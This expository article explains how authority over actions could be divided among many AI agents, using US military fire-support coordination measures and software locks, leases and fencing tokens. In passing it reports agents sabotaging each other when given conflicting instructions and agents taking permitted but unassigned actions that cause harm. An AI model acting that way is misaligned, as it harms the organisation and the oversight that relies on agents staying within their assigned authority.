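# Allocating and deconflicting authority among many autonomous AI agents

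## What it means for an agent to hold authority, and how many agents collide

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a command line or a payment interface, with little or no step-by-step human direction. An organisation that has one agent can easily add more, and those agents will interact, either because someone told them to work together or just because they work in the same environment. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, starts from the premise that a collection of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily a safe and reliable system.

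Someone therefore has to allocate authority, which means deciding which agent may do what. Deconfliction, a military term, means arranging actions, in advance or in progress, so that friendly actors do not obstruct or harm one another. Researchers on distributed computing have already studied at length who may perform which action, on whose authority, and how to revoke that authority, as *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) acknowledges before applying these questions to AI agents. The newer difficulty is that agents increasingly face each other as equals. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output. They struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

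### Permission, assignment and authority

Suppose an engineer's account lets her restart any of her company's dozens of software services, though her team looks after only the search service. One night she notices that the payments service, which belongs to another team, is running slowly. She restarts it without asking and wipes out the transactions in progress. Nothing blocked her, but she still caused an incident. This case is adapted from *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), which notes that the standard engineering term for what she did is an unauthorised change.

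Permission is what the technical system lets someone do, and the engineer had it for every service in the company. Assignment is the work someone has been given, and hers was search. Authority is the recognised right to take a given action on a given thing at a given time, and the payments team had the authority to restart payments. Authority usually follows assignment, but someone can have one without the other. If the head of the payments team had told her to go ahead, she would have gained the authority for that one restart without any change to her permissions or her regular assignment.

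Kanchi writes P for the set of actions that the system permits an agent to take and D for the smaller set that its instructions assign to it. The problem is the actions that are in P but not in D. She argues that this gap is a normal feature of organisations, not a configuration mistake, because administrators grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments follow tasks and may change every hour.

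The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) distinguishes responsibility from accountability. Responsibility means that others expect a person to perform a duty to a commonly accepted standard. Accountability means accepting the outcomes of action or inaction. The payments team was responsible for keeping payments running. If the company followed the doctrine, the engineer's own manager would be accountable for the restart even if he slept through it, because commanders answer for what happens under their command whether or not they knew about it or were at fault.

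A commander who delegates authority remains accountable for the result. NDU Press (2017), in a text for American officers, likewise says that a superior keeps full responsibility for the whole force when delegating authority to a subordinate. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply these ideas to AI and insist that delegation is more than dividing up a task. Their definition includes a transfer of accountability as well as authority, which is in slight tension with the military rule. The military rule looks safer for present-day agents. Anthropic observes that agents have no reputation to lose, so it is hard to see how one could be held accountable, and the person or organisation that deployed it must be accountable instead.

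Under the doctrine, it is also an error to assign responsibility without authority, because it is difficult to see how responsibility can exist without it. For example, an agent that is ordered to keep a service running but has no right to restart it is responsible in name only.

Passing on a message is also different from holding authority. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes between participants who may deliver a message, those who may approve an action and those who may carry it out. In its reimbursement example, one agent can forward the claim that somebody approved a payment without having the right to approve or trigger it. An agent that hears "this is approved" from another agent still has to check whether the approval exists.

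### Counting who may act

For each action a, let O(a) be the set of agents with authority to take it. An action includes its object, so restarting one server and restarting another are different actions. O(a) can change from hour to hour as assignments change. If O(a) has exactly one member, that agent has exclusive authority. If O(a) is empty, there is a gap, and if it has two or more members, there is an overlap.

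O(a) depends on authority, not permission. In the engineer's company, dozens of people had the technical means to restart payments, but O(restart payments) contained only the payments team. O(a) also doesn't show who will act. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook on system safety, describes a steel plant where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. A chart of the plant might well have listed both departments as entitled to make the repair, but in practice there was a gap. The term "gap" covers both actions that no agent has authority to take and actions that every agent leaves to another.

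Two agents' authority can overlap without causing a conflict. If both may restart a crashed server and one does so, the other has nothing left to do, and if the first agent has crashed too, the second is a useful backup. Conflict begins when two agents each claim a right to actions that cannot all be carried out. A system can let agents overlap freely and catch the conflicts later. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), for example, several agents may propose settings for the same equipment on a power grid, and every proposal passes through a common procedure that fixes one final value before any equipment receives an instruction.

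Overlap can even be worth the extra computation. Anthropic ran two searches for security flaws in the same open-source projects, one with independent agents that were each assigned a section of code, and the other with 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the independent agents found 21 flaws, and the coordinated group found 266 using roughly four times as much computation. About half of the group's finds were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, which explains some of the difference. Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, so the independent agents still caught nine that the much larger effort missed. Overlap is more of a problem when agents edit code, because two agents that rewrite the same file can get in each other's way, while two that only read it do not.

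Overlap has a worse record where actors change things. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where several groups worked at once, although these areas made up only a small part of total activity. She also describes the 2002 collision of two aircraft over southern Germany. An automatic onboard system and a ground controller gave conflicting advice on how to avoid the crash, and one pilot followed the system while the other followed the controller. Either source would have saved both aircraft if both pilots had obeyed it, but the pilots lacked a rule about which one prevailed. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues more generally that removing a hazard, or making it much less likely by other means, is usually more effective than adding redundancy.

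The set O(a) alone does not show whether its members can act separately or only together. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a bank. If a case handler can pay a client directly, one participant is enough. If the case handler can only request the payment and a reviewer must approve it, the payment needs both. If two case handlers can each pay directly, there are also two participants, but either can act alone. The paper calls the arrangement with the reviewer separation and the one with the second handler replication. It tells them apart by looking for groups that can bring about an outcome but could not do so without every member.

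They use "authority" to mean the power that a system grants, which is closer to permission as defined above. They measured it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, over a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the working folder. In the two modes that require approval, Codex could cause 597 of the outcomes, but 279 of those required two participants. In the Full Access mode, it could cause all 599 alone, so the main change was that nobody else had to agree. Helper agents that Codex starts had the same power as the main agent, so adding them increased the number of agents with that power without adding a check.

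### Four agents' worth of work and three agents

Suppose a company runs three agents on its servers. A security agent looks for intruders and isolates any machine they have entered. A reliability agent must keep the customer-facing machines online. A cost agent may shut down machines that stand idle. Nobody gave any of them the backups. For the server that takes customer orders, the company's rules come to this:

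| Action a | O(a) | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the server off from the network | {security} | exclusive authority |
| Reconnect the server | {reliability} | exclusive authority |
| Power the server off | {security, cost} | overlap |
| Check that the latest backup works | ∅ | gap |

One night the security agent finds signs of an intruder and disconnects the server from the network. The reliability agent registers an outage and reconnects it. The security agent disconnects it again. Each action has exactly one owner, and both owners stay within their authority, yet their claims conflict because the server cannot be on and off the network at once. Exclusive authority over each action is therefore not enough to prevent a collision. The agents' authority overlaps on the server itself, because the union of O(a) across every action that touches the server is the set of all three agents.

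Suppose the reliability agent gives up. The server receives no traffic, so it looks idle and the cost agent powers it off. This wipes the working memory that investigators needed to trace the intruder. The company then decides to rebuild the machine and discovers that the backups stopped working in the spring. Some of these steps are easy to undo and others are impossible. Tomašev and colleagues use this distinction to justify stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as flagging an entry in it.

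The nearest published analogue is Kanchi's simulated security queue. Two agents each own one incident, and both need the same escalation slot before a deadline. Their role permits them to alter any incident in the queue, including the other agent's. Both can finish with two rounds to spare, so a missed deadline is always avoidable. Kanchi's agents compete for a slot, whereas the three agents above have conflicting duties on one machine. In both settings, agents can do damage without malice or stolen credentials.

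The example raises three questions that need separate answers. Who owns an action, so that other agents know to leave it alone? Who handles the work that no list of duties mentions, which in this case is the backups? And who prevails when two agents have conflicting claims? Agents left to settle a conflict themselves may resort to sabotage, as happened when Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for rewriting one program. The number of possible collisions also grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents make three pairs, and 45 make 990, so a company cannot rely on having each agent negotiate with every other.

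### Why compare agents with armed forces

Armed forces have had to answer the same three questions with many armed actors who each see part of the field, little time to decide, and errors that nobody can reverse. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) already applies the American definition of command and control to AI agents, and notes that the definition leaves open who performs each function. Militaries also publish investigations of their failures, some of them very detailed. The U.S. Navy's inquiry into the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a fighter from an American carrier in December 2024, runs to 152 pages, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, reconstructed the death of an American corporal in the Gulf War of 1991. An armoured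 unit had crossed the boundary between two army corps, where coordination had broken down, and fired on American engineers. GAO estimated that 7 minutes and 15 seconds passed between the first shots and the fatal ones. Two Army investigating officers had cleared everyone involved, but GAO found their work incomplete, and the first had overlooked an audio recording of the incident, so official inquiries deserve some suspicion too.

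Fratricide is the killing or wounding of one's own or allied forces by friendly fire. The label can be contentious. After one American aircraft shot down another, an F-16, on 4 December 2026, Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) attributed the term "friendly fire" to US Central Command, while Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reported that the Pentagon would speak only of "incorrect targeting". Fratricide accounted for 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 war, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for Congress. In 58 earlier cases of direct fire from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, the US Army attributed 45 percent to failures of coordination and 26 percent to misidentification. The exact shares matter less than the prominence of coordination, because the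 figures give each case a single cause, while the Office of Technology Assessment found that most incidents end a chain of several mistakes. Lines on a shared map, showing who may fire where, can address failures of coordination, which are also the part of the problem most likely to carry over to software agents, different as they are from soldiers. *Who Goes There* also cautions against trying to eliminate fratricide altogether, because rules of engagement can become so restrictive that enemy fire kills more people than the rules save. By inference, a company could make the same mistake with its order server by requiring so many approvals to isolate it that the intruder has finished before the last one arrives.

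## How armed forces divide the authority to fire

A howitzer crew can hit a target it cannot see, on ground where another unit is operating, with shells that pass through airspace that friendly aircraft use. In an agent system, this ability would count as permission, but the crew may still lack the authority to fire.

Armed forces divide the authority to fire by first assigning ground to commanders, then marking lines and areas on a shared map that make it easier or harder to fire into particular places. The fullest public account of the American rules is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), or Joint Publication 3-09. Some details may have changed since then. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, still lists the manual but gives no edition dates, and only holders of a military identity card can open the current texts online. The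 Army's own fire support manual is newer, dating from August 2024, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025).

### Command and support

Unity of command means that one person commands all the forces working towards an objective. The U.S. Army's older manual *Fire Support* (2011) lists it among the principles of joint operations. Unity of command makes disputes easy to settle, because both sides answer to the same person, but it often can't be achieved. Countries in a coalition rarely, if ever, give up command of their own troops, so those troops have at least two chains of command, one national and one multinational.

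The fallback is unity of effort, in which forces coordinate towards a common objective even if they do not share a commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for it within the American forces too, because a joint force's land, sea and air components can often find and hit the same targets. For coalitions, the Joint Chiefs recommend liaison officers and coordination centres.

The joint force commander also designates who supports whom. The supported commander states what he needs, and the supporting commander allocates resources to meet those needs. This arrangement can last for a whole campaign, recur from time to time or cover a single target. The roles can also reverse. Aircraft usually support ground troops, but when army artillery fires at enemy air defences so that aircraft can get through, the land commander is supporting the air commander. According to the 2011 Army manual, land commanders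 were used to being supported and now find themselves in both roles. Being the supported commander is therefore a role in a particular task and a poor guide to rank.

### Ground and the right to engage

The authority to engage targets starts with the joint force commander responsible for the operational area, who may delegate it to subordinates. A supported commander may also grant it to a supporting one. Once delegated, the authority to engage a given target stays with the commander to whom the targeting process assigned that target, even if another commander has a gun in range. Delegation can extend down to a single aircrew, which may find an urgent target, identify it, decide to attack and carry out the attack. The supported commander keeps his legal obligations regardless of who fires.

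An area of operations is the ground or sea that a higher commander assigns to a subordinate. Inside it, the land or maritime commander decides which targets come first, what should happen to them and when, even if someone else's aircraft will bomb them. Any commander with an area can divide it among subordinates by drawing boundaries that all the services must respect. Where areas do not touch, the higher headquarters is responsible for the ground between them.

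Boundaries between units set the most important default. Inside its own boundary, a unit may move and fire without close coordination with its neighbours, unless another rule restricts it. It does not normally fire across the boundary unless the neighbour has agreed or the target lies beyond a line past which no agreement is needed. It also normally has to coordinate when smoke or illumination shells fired into its own area affect the neighbour.

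Some commanders have tasks that span every area. The air commander, for example, usually leads the overall effort to attack enemy forces and supplies before they reach the front. He may plan strikes inside a land commander's area, but if a strike would do harm there, he has to change the plan, resolve the issue with the land commander or refer it to the joint force commander. The joint force commander is then the arbiter, meaning a person, agent or rule with the power to decide between conflicting claims.

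The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) describes an exercise in which two divisions could have converged on each other from opposite directions because there were no division boundaries. Staffs without clear boundaries also sent several units' weapons and sensors after the same targets. Logan's *Forging Lethality* (2026) reports from a multinational training centre that effective units avoid a chaotic "fires knife fight" by defining what brigades and battalions are each responsible for. These are instructors' judgements about simulated or staged battles, and nobody ran the same battle with and without boundaries, but the judgements agree and the mechanism is easy to see.

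### Measures that open ground

Asking the neighbour every time would be slow, and some places need more protection than a boundary gives. Commanders therefore adjust the default with fire support coordination measures. These are lines or areas marked on a shared map to show who may fire there and whom they must ask or tell first. A measure can be permissive, which removes a duty to ask, or restrictive, which adds one.

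| Permissive measure | Who sets it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fire line | Usually a brigade or division commander, sometimes a battalion | Beyond the line, ground and naval guns may fire without asking the commander who owns the area. Short of it, outsiders must ask |
| Battlefield coordination line | Commander of a Marine air-ground task force | Between this line and the fire support coordination line, Marine aircraft may attack without asking the ground commander. Artillery may fire too if it avoids airspace set aside for aircraft |
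| Fire support coordination line | Land or amphibious commander | Short of the line, aircraft need that commander's approval. Beyond it, attackers coordinate with every affected commander |
| Free-fire area | Commander with authority over the area, usually a division or higher | Any weapon may fire without asking |
| Kill box | Supported component commander, in consultation with others | Aircraft may attack ground targets inside without asking. Aircraft and troops outside the plan keep out |

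None of these measures makes a target lawful. For four of the five, the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that designating the measure "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately", and they note that the fire support coordination line does not create a free-fire area beyond it. The measures only determine whom to consult about a target that the unit already has authority to attack.

A battery can fire beyond a coordinated fire line without the consent of the commander on the ground, which makes attacks there quicker. Commanders therefore put the line as close to their own troops as they can without hampering movement. Only that consent is waived, so the battery still has to coordinate the airspace its shells pass through.

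The fire support coordination line is harder to read, because it restricts different people on each side. An air commander needs the land commander's approval to strike short of it, and the land commander must coordinate with others affected by the attack before firing beyond it. The manual's text requires coordination for attacks beyond the line, but a diagram a few pages later requires attackers only to "inform all affected commanders", which would let a pilot attack without waiting for a reply. The land commander's area continues beyond the line and he still sets priorities there, so the line is not a boundary.

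The Marines usually want the fire support coordination line close to the front, so that their artillery can cover the near side and their aircraft can attack freely on the far side. A higher commander may put it well beyond the range of Marine guns. The enemy then has a sanctuary in the strip that the guns cannot reach and where aircraft cannot attack without coordination. The Marines invented an extra line, the battlefield coordination line, to open that strip to their aircraft.

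A kill box lets participating aircraft attack ground targets without a controller directing each strike, and gives them a block of airspace free of friendly shells. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Responsive Air Support* describes a forerunner from the defence of Saudi Arabia before the Gulf War of 1991. To deconflict aircraft and targets beyond the fire support coordination line, planners used the Saudi grid for air combat to divide the theatre into "kill zones" of thirty square miles, then split each zone into compass quadrants.

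Because the lines move with the fighting, commanders can distribute a series of future lines beforehand and activate each with a short order. The operations staff should then confirm with every liaison team that it has received the change. Staff can easily skip this step, and in exercises that the U.S. Army reviewed, one division assumed that its subordinates had received an order once it was sent.

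### Measures that close ground

| Restrictive measure | Who sets it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| No-fire area | A unit of any size | No fires into the area, and no effects of fires |
| Restrictive fire area | Normally a battalion or higher | Fires within the stated limits may go ahead. Anything beyond the limits needs coordination with the headquarters that set them |
| Restrictive fire line | The commander over two converging forces | No fires or effects across the line without coordination with the force they would affect |
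| Airspace coordination area | The airspace control authority if formal, a battalion or higher if informal | Surface fires keep clear of a block of air, so that aircraft inside are reasonably safe |

Forces may not fire into a no-fire area, with two exceptions. The headquarters that set the area may approve fires one mission at a time. If an enemy inside the area attacks a friendly force and the commander under attack judges that the need to respond is immediate, the commander may fire back with the minimum needed to protect that force.

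Armed forces use a restrictive fire line when friendly units converge, such as when an armoured column is about to link up with paratroopers who hold a bridge. Neither unit could safely set the line alone, so the officer who commands both draws it, usually nearer to the paratroopers to give the column more room to manoeuvre and fire.

Formal airspace coordination areas require detailed planning, so units more often use informal ones, which separate aircraft from shells by time, horizontal distance or altitude. For instance, aircraft might stay west of a road for ten minutes while artillery fires east of it.

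The Joint Chiefs of Staff also class zones of fire as restrictive measures. The naval commander divides the land into zones and assigns them to ships, and a higher headquarters does the same for artillery units. Each ship or unit is responsible for engaging targets in its zone. Zones of fire are the only measure here that creates a duty to act, since the others only regulate actions that somebody already wants to take.

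In both tables, restricting fire generally takes less authority than permitting it. A unit of any size can declare a no-fire area, but opening an area to every weapon usually takes a division commander, and a kill box takes a component commander. The coordinated fire line is a partial exception, since a battalion can sometimes set one. The difference makes sense because permitting fire needlessly can kill friendly troops, while too much restriction usually leads to a delay or a missed target.

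### One fire mission across a boundary

Suppose that two brigades of one division face north side by side, with the 1st Brigade in the west and the 2nd in the east. The 2nd Brigade has a coordinated fire line 4 kilometres in front of its forward troops, and the division's fire support coordination line is 30 kilometres out. An observer from the 1st Brigade sees an enemy mortar team 600 metres inside the 2nd Brigade's area, 3 kilometres in front of its troops. The 1st Brigade's howitzers can reach the team. The manual's rules produce these checks:

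1. **Target.** The observer identifies the team as hostile. The staff confirm that the brigade holds delegated authority to engage, that the rules of engagement allow it and that the location is not on the no-strike list of protected places. They also check the restricted target list, which holds valid targets with special conditions.
2. **Boundary.** The target is in the neighbour's area, so the default is not to fire without coordination.
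3. **Coordinated fire line.** The line would waive the neighbour's consent only beyond 4 kilometres. The team is at 3, so the 1st Brigade must ask. The 2nd Brigade checks whether it has a patrol nearby and agrees.
4. **Restrictive measures on the ground.** The 2nd Brigade has a no-fire area with a radius of 500 metres around a clinic, whose centre is 900 metres from the mortar team. The edge is therefore 400 metres from the target. If the shells' errors and fragments reach no more than 250 metres, their effects stay outside. A restrictive fire area over the road bans smoke, but the brigade wants to fire high explosive. No friendly forces are converging, so there is no restrictive fire line.
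5. **Airspace.** The shells will rise through an airspace coordination area where friendly helicopters are flying for the next ten minutes. The brigade can wait, fire along a different path or ask the airspace controllers to move the helicopters.
6. **Fire support coordination line.** The target is well short of it. An air strike would need the land commander's approval, but the line adds nothing for howitzers.
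7. **Firing.** The controllers move the helicopters and the battery fires. Its staff keep tracking friendly positions throughout the engagement, in case someone walks into the area.

This is clearance, which means confirming before an action that everyone entitled to object to it has had the chance. Much of it is looking things up on a map or a list, which a computer can do quickly. Only the neighbour and the airspace controllers had to answer a question, and most of the delay comes from waiting for their replies.

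If the mortar team had been 5 kilometres out, the third check would have needed no conversation. If the 2nd Brigade had not answered its radio, the 1st Brigade's commander could still have fired under the boundary rule, provided the enemy was positively identified and there was no time to coordinate. Units using this exception should use direct or observed fire, so that somebody can see where the rounds land. The exception covers coordination with the neighbouring ground unit and does not mention the helicopters.

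The Army and Air Force placed airspace controllers at the division after the coalition command in Iraq reported in 2007 that the Army and the joint forces could not adequately deconflict crowded airspace. *Updating the TACS/AAGS for Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Neuenswander, 2025) describes how the two services experimented for four years with a joint team at the division's main command post and published the procedures in 2014. Where such a team exists, the authority that controls the theatre's airspace can delegate a block of it to the division, so a brigade's request does not have to go as far up the chain of command.

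### Four classes of agent action

No source applies these measures to AI agents, so the comparison here is an inference. The defaults in the manual fall into four classes, and a company could sort its agents' actions in the same way:

- **Free.** The agent acts without consulting anyone, like a battery firing into a free-fire area.
- **Notify.** The agent tells those affected and then acts without waiting, as in the weaker reading of the rule beyond the fire support coordination line.
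- **Ask.** The agent waits for a yes from a named owner, like a battery firing across a boundary.
- **Forbidden.** The agent does not act, as with a no-fire area. Only whoever set the rule can lift it, and only for one occasion.

In the order server example, the class of an action can depend on the server's condition as well as on which of the three agents takes it, so the table separates an ordinary fault from an isolation after an intrusion.

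| Action on the order server | Security agent | Reliability agent | Cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it off from the network | notify reliability | ask security | forbidden |
| Reconnect it after an ordinary fault | ask reliability | free | forbidden |
| Reconnect it after an isolation | ask reliability | ask security | forbidden |
| Power it off when idle | notify reliability | forbidden | notify reliability |
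| Power it off during an isolation | free | forbidden | forbidden |

The bad night now goes differently. The security agent disconnects the server and notifies the reliability agent, which detects the outage but must ask the security agent before reconnecting the server. The security agent refuses while the intruder is active. The server receives no traffic and looks idle, but the cost agent may not power off an isolated server, so the evidence in its memory survives. The isolation works like a temporary no-fire area around the server. This assumes that the three agents read the same record of the server's condition. A cost agent with an old copy would see an idle server that it was allowed to power off.

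Let c(i, a, s) be the class of action a for agent i when the server is in condition s. O(a), the set of agents with authority to take action a, contains every agent for which c is free or notify. An agent for which c is ask joins O(a) for a single action once the owner has agreed. During an isolation, O(reconnect) starts empty and gains a member only when security and reliability agree. If they cannot agree, the server stays offline until an arbiter decides.

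For actions not listed in any table, the military default would be "free inside your own area, ask outside it". That works only if every server, file and account belongs to some agent's area. The company's backups belong to nobody, so an agent would have no one to ask about them. The four classes also don't require any agent to test the backups. That duty would have to come from something like a zone of fire, which would make one agent responsible for whatever appears in its part of the system.

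The forbidden class needs more thought than the others because a company might want an exception for emergencies, just as soldiers may fire into a no-fire area in self-defence. But the agent proposing to break the rule would also judge whether the emergency is real, so it seems safer to leave the exception out at first and have a person lift the rule when necessary. The military asymmetry does look worth copying, so that any agent could place a hold on things in its own area but only a person could open an area to everyone.

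### What clearance costs in time

The harm from stopping to ask permission is clearest in counterfire, which means firing at enemy artillery after it has revealed its position. The enemy guns may leave within minutes, and shells that arrive later hit empty ground. *The Counterfire Conundrum* (Arrol, 2021) describes a division's artillery commander who had just spent a week with three lieutenant colonels learning how to use airspace safely. He told them he would fire even if the shells violated an air coordination area. "It's either shoot with some risk or don't shoot at all," he said.

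Arrol, an Army officer, partly sides with the commander. Firing without regard to airspace moves most of the risk to friendly forces onto the aircrews, while holding fire leaves all of it with the ground troops. On a simple comparison of expected losses, the guns should fire at once only if pL is less than W, where p is the chance that an uncleared shot hits a friendly aircraft, L is the loss if it does, and W is the expected loss on the ground from waiting. Arrol considers a similar calculation and concludes that it is not easy to do, because nobody knows what a lost aircraft or a lost battery would have been worth later in the war. He also rejects the old artillery saying "big sky, little bullet", which amounts to assuming that p is close to zero. A more basic problem is that the person who decides is not the person who may be shot down, so an "acceptable" risk has to be acceptable to both.

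His main evidence for a solution is Warfighter 21-04, an exercise in which the 1st Armored Division answered enemy artillery much faster than the historical average for fires below the coordinating altitude (the height at which control of the airspace changes hands). The staff had worked out beforehand where artillery duels would probably happen and planned aircraft routes that avoided those areas. The computer then compared each target with the map. If it found no violation of a fire support or airspace measure, the guns fired, often without anyone actively clearing the shot. The Air Force team that controlled the airspace had agreed to this in advance and accepted the remaining risk on behalf of the air commander. In terms of the four classes, planning moved many shots from "ask" to "free".

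The evidence is thin because Arrol gives no times in minutes, the battle was an exercise, and the division had prepared with several weeks of training at the base where his own unit works. The U.S. Army's *1st Cav. DIVARTY* reports that another division's artillery headquarters cut its counterfire response from seven minutes to about three and a half during training. Those times run from radar detection to firing, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from faster clearance. But the improved time is so short that a neighbour who took two minutes to answer would use up more than half of it.

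Advance clearance also requires people to learn the procedures before they need them. In Small Wars Journal (2025), staff of an American corps compared two exercises. Before the first, they taught their divisions how the corps cleared airspace and chose targets. Before the second, they largely skipped this teaching. Shared understanding suffered, and they spent considerable effort aligning the divisions remotely during the exercise.

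Two changes could push clearance back up to a more distant headquarters, where it would probably take longer. The Army wants smaller and more scattered command posts because large ones make good targets, but Neuenswander warns that a division would lose control of its airspace if its post were too small for the joint airspace team. The Air Force has also announced cuts of up to 44 percent in the liaison staff it assigns to Army units, from about 3,700 people to a little over 2,000.

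By inference, isolating the order server belongs in the notify class because delay could do harm. Reconnecting it can wait, so the agent can ask first. As in Warfighter 21-04, the people who will bear the consequences should decide whether to let one agent act without asking. Here, those are the people responsible for keeping the order server online.

Arrol hopes that automation will eventually remove the trade-off. He compares such a system to the interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which let a machine gun fire forward between the propeller blades. Software that tracked every aircraft and gun could similarly block an unsafe shot within milliseconds and allow all others. In 2021 this was a proposal, and it depended on complete, current data on the airspace.

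### What unclear words cost

Every check in the fire mission above assumes that both brigades mean the same thing by "no-fire area", but military users of such terms have not always agreed on their meanings. In *Coordination Measures*, Roberts, Shafer and Pope (2022) admit that they had wrongly believed an airspace coordinating measure, such as a restricted operating zone in which aircraft circle, protected those aircraft from friendly artillery as well as from other aircraft. One of them had taught at the Air Force's school for air operations centres, and the other two had been chiefs of combat operations.

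A review of American and NATO doctrine and a proposed software tool found more than 160 usages of such measures. One joint publication listed some measures as fire support measures, while another publication and the standard format for military messages listed them as airspace measures. An artillery officer and an air controller could therefore each follow a valid publication and disagree about what a zone on the map required.

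The three officers took the problem to an Army and Air Force forum. From May 2010 the Joint Forces Command organised a series of online meetings and a working group with specialists in fires, airspace and command, along with coalition partners. By December they had cut 168 usages to 97 and sorted them into seven categories, including separate ones for fire support, airspace and manoeuvre. They kept only five airspace measures, which every airspace and fires system was supposed to recognise. They also changed the rule so that nobody may fly or shoot through any of the five without coordinating first. Experienced users had believed all along that this was the rule, so the change was probably wise, since people in a hurry act on what they think a term means.

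The five remain in the 2019 joint manual, which adds a sixth, an altitude below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly. That edition also changed the definitions of the coordinated fire line, the free-fire area, the restrictive fire area and the restrictive fire line, so the terms were still changing nine years after the reform began. The reformers had also postponed measures for air and maritime defence to later rounds.

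A shorter list did not stop people from misusing the terms. In the exercises of fiscal year 2024, the Center for Army Lessons Learned found that corps often used the fire support coordination line as if it were a boundary between units. When the line moved, each unit's area of responsibility appeared to move too, which caused confusion. A year earlier, the U.S. Army had described a division that advanced until its coordinated fire line merged with the fire support coordination line. This eliminated the division's deep area, the strip between the two lines where it attacks enemy forces before they reach its brigades. The corps ended up using its own resources to prepare the way for brigades, which is normally the division's job. Both reviews recommend setting clear boundaries and using coordination measures only to speed up or restrict fire inside them.

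Software agents face a similar problem, though this is again an inference. If the security agent marks the order server "on hold", the reliability agent might read this as "do not reconnect" and the cost agent as "not in use". Such misreadings are less likely if the label gives the class for each agent and action, who set it, and when it ends. Similarly, each military measure drawn on the map names the headquarters that established it and the time from which it applies. The officers' experience also suggests testing the labels on those who will use them, because three specialists misunderstood theirs for years without knowing it.

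## How software gives one agent at a time the right to act

Rules like the ones above determine which agents may take an action, but sometimes only one of the permitted agents should act at a time. Suppose the company runs two copies of its reliability agent, A and B, in case one crashes. Both are allowed to edit the order server's configuration file. If both read the file, change different lines and write the whole file back, the later write erases the earlier change. To prevent this, one agent has to finish its edit before the other starts.

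### Locks and leases

A lock is a record that one holder may use something and that everyone else must wait. For example, agent A asks a lock service for the lock on a file, edits the file and then releases the lock. Agent B can get the lock only after A releases it.

The strength a lock needs depends on how much harm its failure would do. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect data. If a lock fails and two programs do the same job, the owner may pay a few extra cents or send an email twice. If they change the same data at once, they may corrupt a file or cause a wrong dose of a drug. The configuration file needs the kind of lock that protects data.

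If agent A crashes while it holds a plain lock, agent B waits forever. The lock service can't safely give the lock to B, because it can't tell whether A has crashed or is just slow.

A lease is an exclusive claim that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for workstations that kept copies of files from a shared server. If a holder crashes, the others wait only until the lease expires.

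Short terms reduce that wait but require more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a workstation that reads a file R times a second under a lease of t seconds contacts the server once every 1 + Rt reads. They measured R as 0.864, so for a file that nobody else was using, a 10-second lease cut these contacts to 1/(1 + 8.64), or about 10 percent of the number without leases. Longer terms saved little more. The holder must also subtract from its term the time the grant took to arrive and an allowance for clock error, so that it stops before the server can give the lease to anyone else.

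An AI agent may be a poor judge of when to renew its lease. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Anthropic's model Claude can't tell the time and will spend hours running tests if left alone. It therefore seems sensible for the program that runs the agent to renew the lease, with a cap on renewals so that a stuck agent eventually loses it.

### The write that arrives too late

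A lease can expire while its holder is only stalled, and the holder may then carry on as if nothing had happened. The usual protection is a fencing token, a number that the lock service raises each time it grants the lease. The holder attaches its token to every request, and the file store refuses any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received. This timeline adapts Kleppmann's example:

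| Second | Event | Highest token received by the store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A takes a 60-second lease with token 33 and reads the file | 33 |
| 10 | A stalls before writing | 33 |
| 60 | A's lease expires | 33 |
| 61 | B takes the lease with token 34, reads the file and writes its change | 34 |
| 75 | A wakes and sends its own change with token 33 | 34, so the store refuses the write |

Without tokens, A's late write would erase B's change. Checking the clock just before writing would not prevent this, because A might stall between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write that A sent on time. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to arrive.

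Reads must carry tokens too. Suppose only writes carried them, and A resumed after B had read the file but before B had written to it. The store would not yet have received token 34, so it would accept A's write, which B would then overwrite. If B's read had carried token 34, the store would have refused A's write. The etcd project, which maintains software for coordinating programs across machines, publishes two small programs that reproduce the expired lease and the refused write.

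*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes the same device in Google's lock service. Burrows reports that an existing file server needs only one added test to reject old tokens. For servers that lack the test, Chubby can withhold a lock for up to a minute after its holder fails, which gives delayed requests time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a request delayed by 90 seconds could still arrive after another client has the lock. Many of the things that AI agents use, such as email accounts, can't compare tokens either, so requests to them would presumably have to pass through a program that checks the token first.

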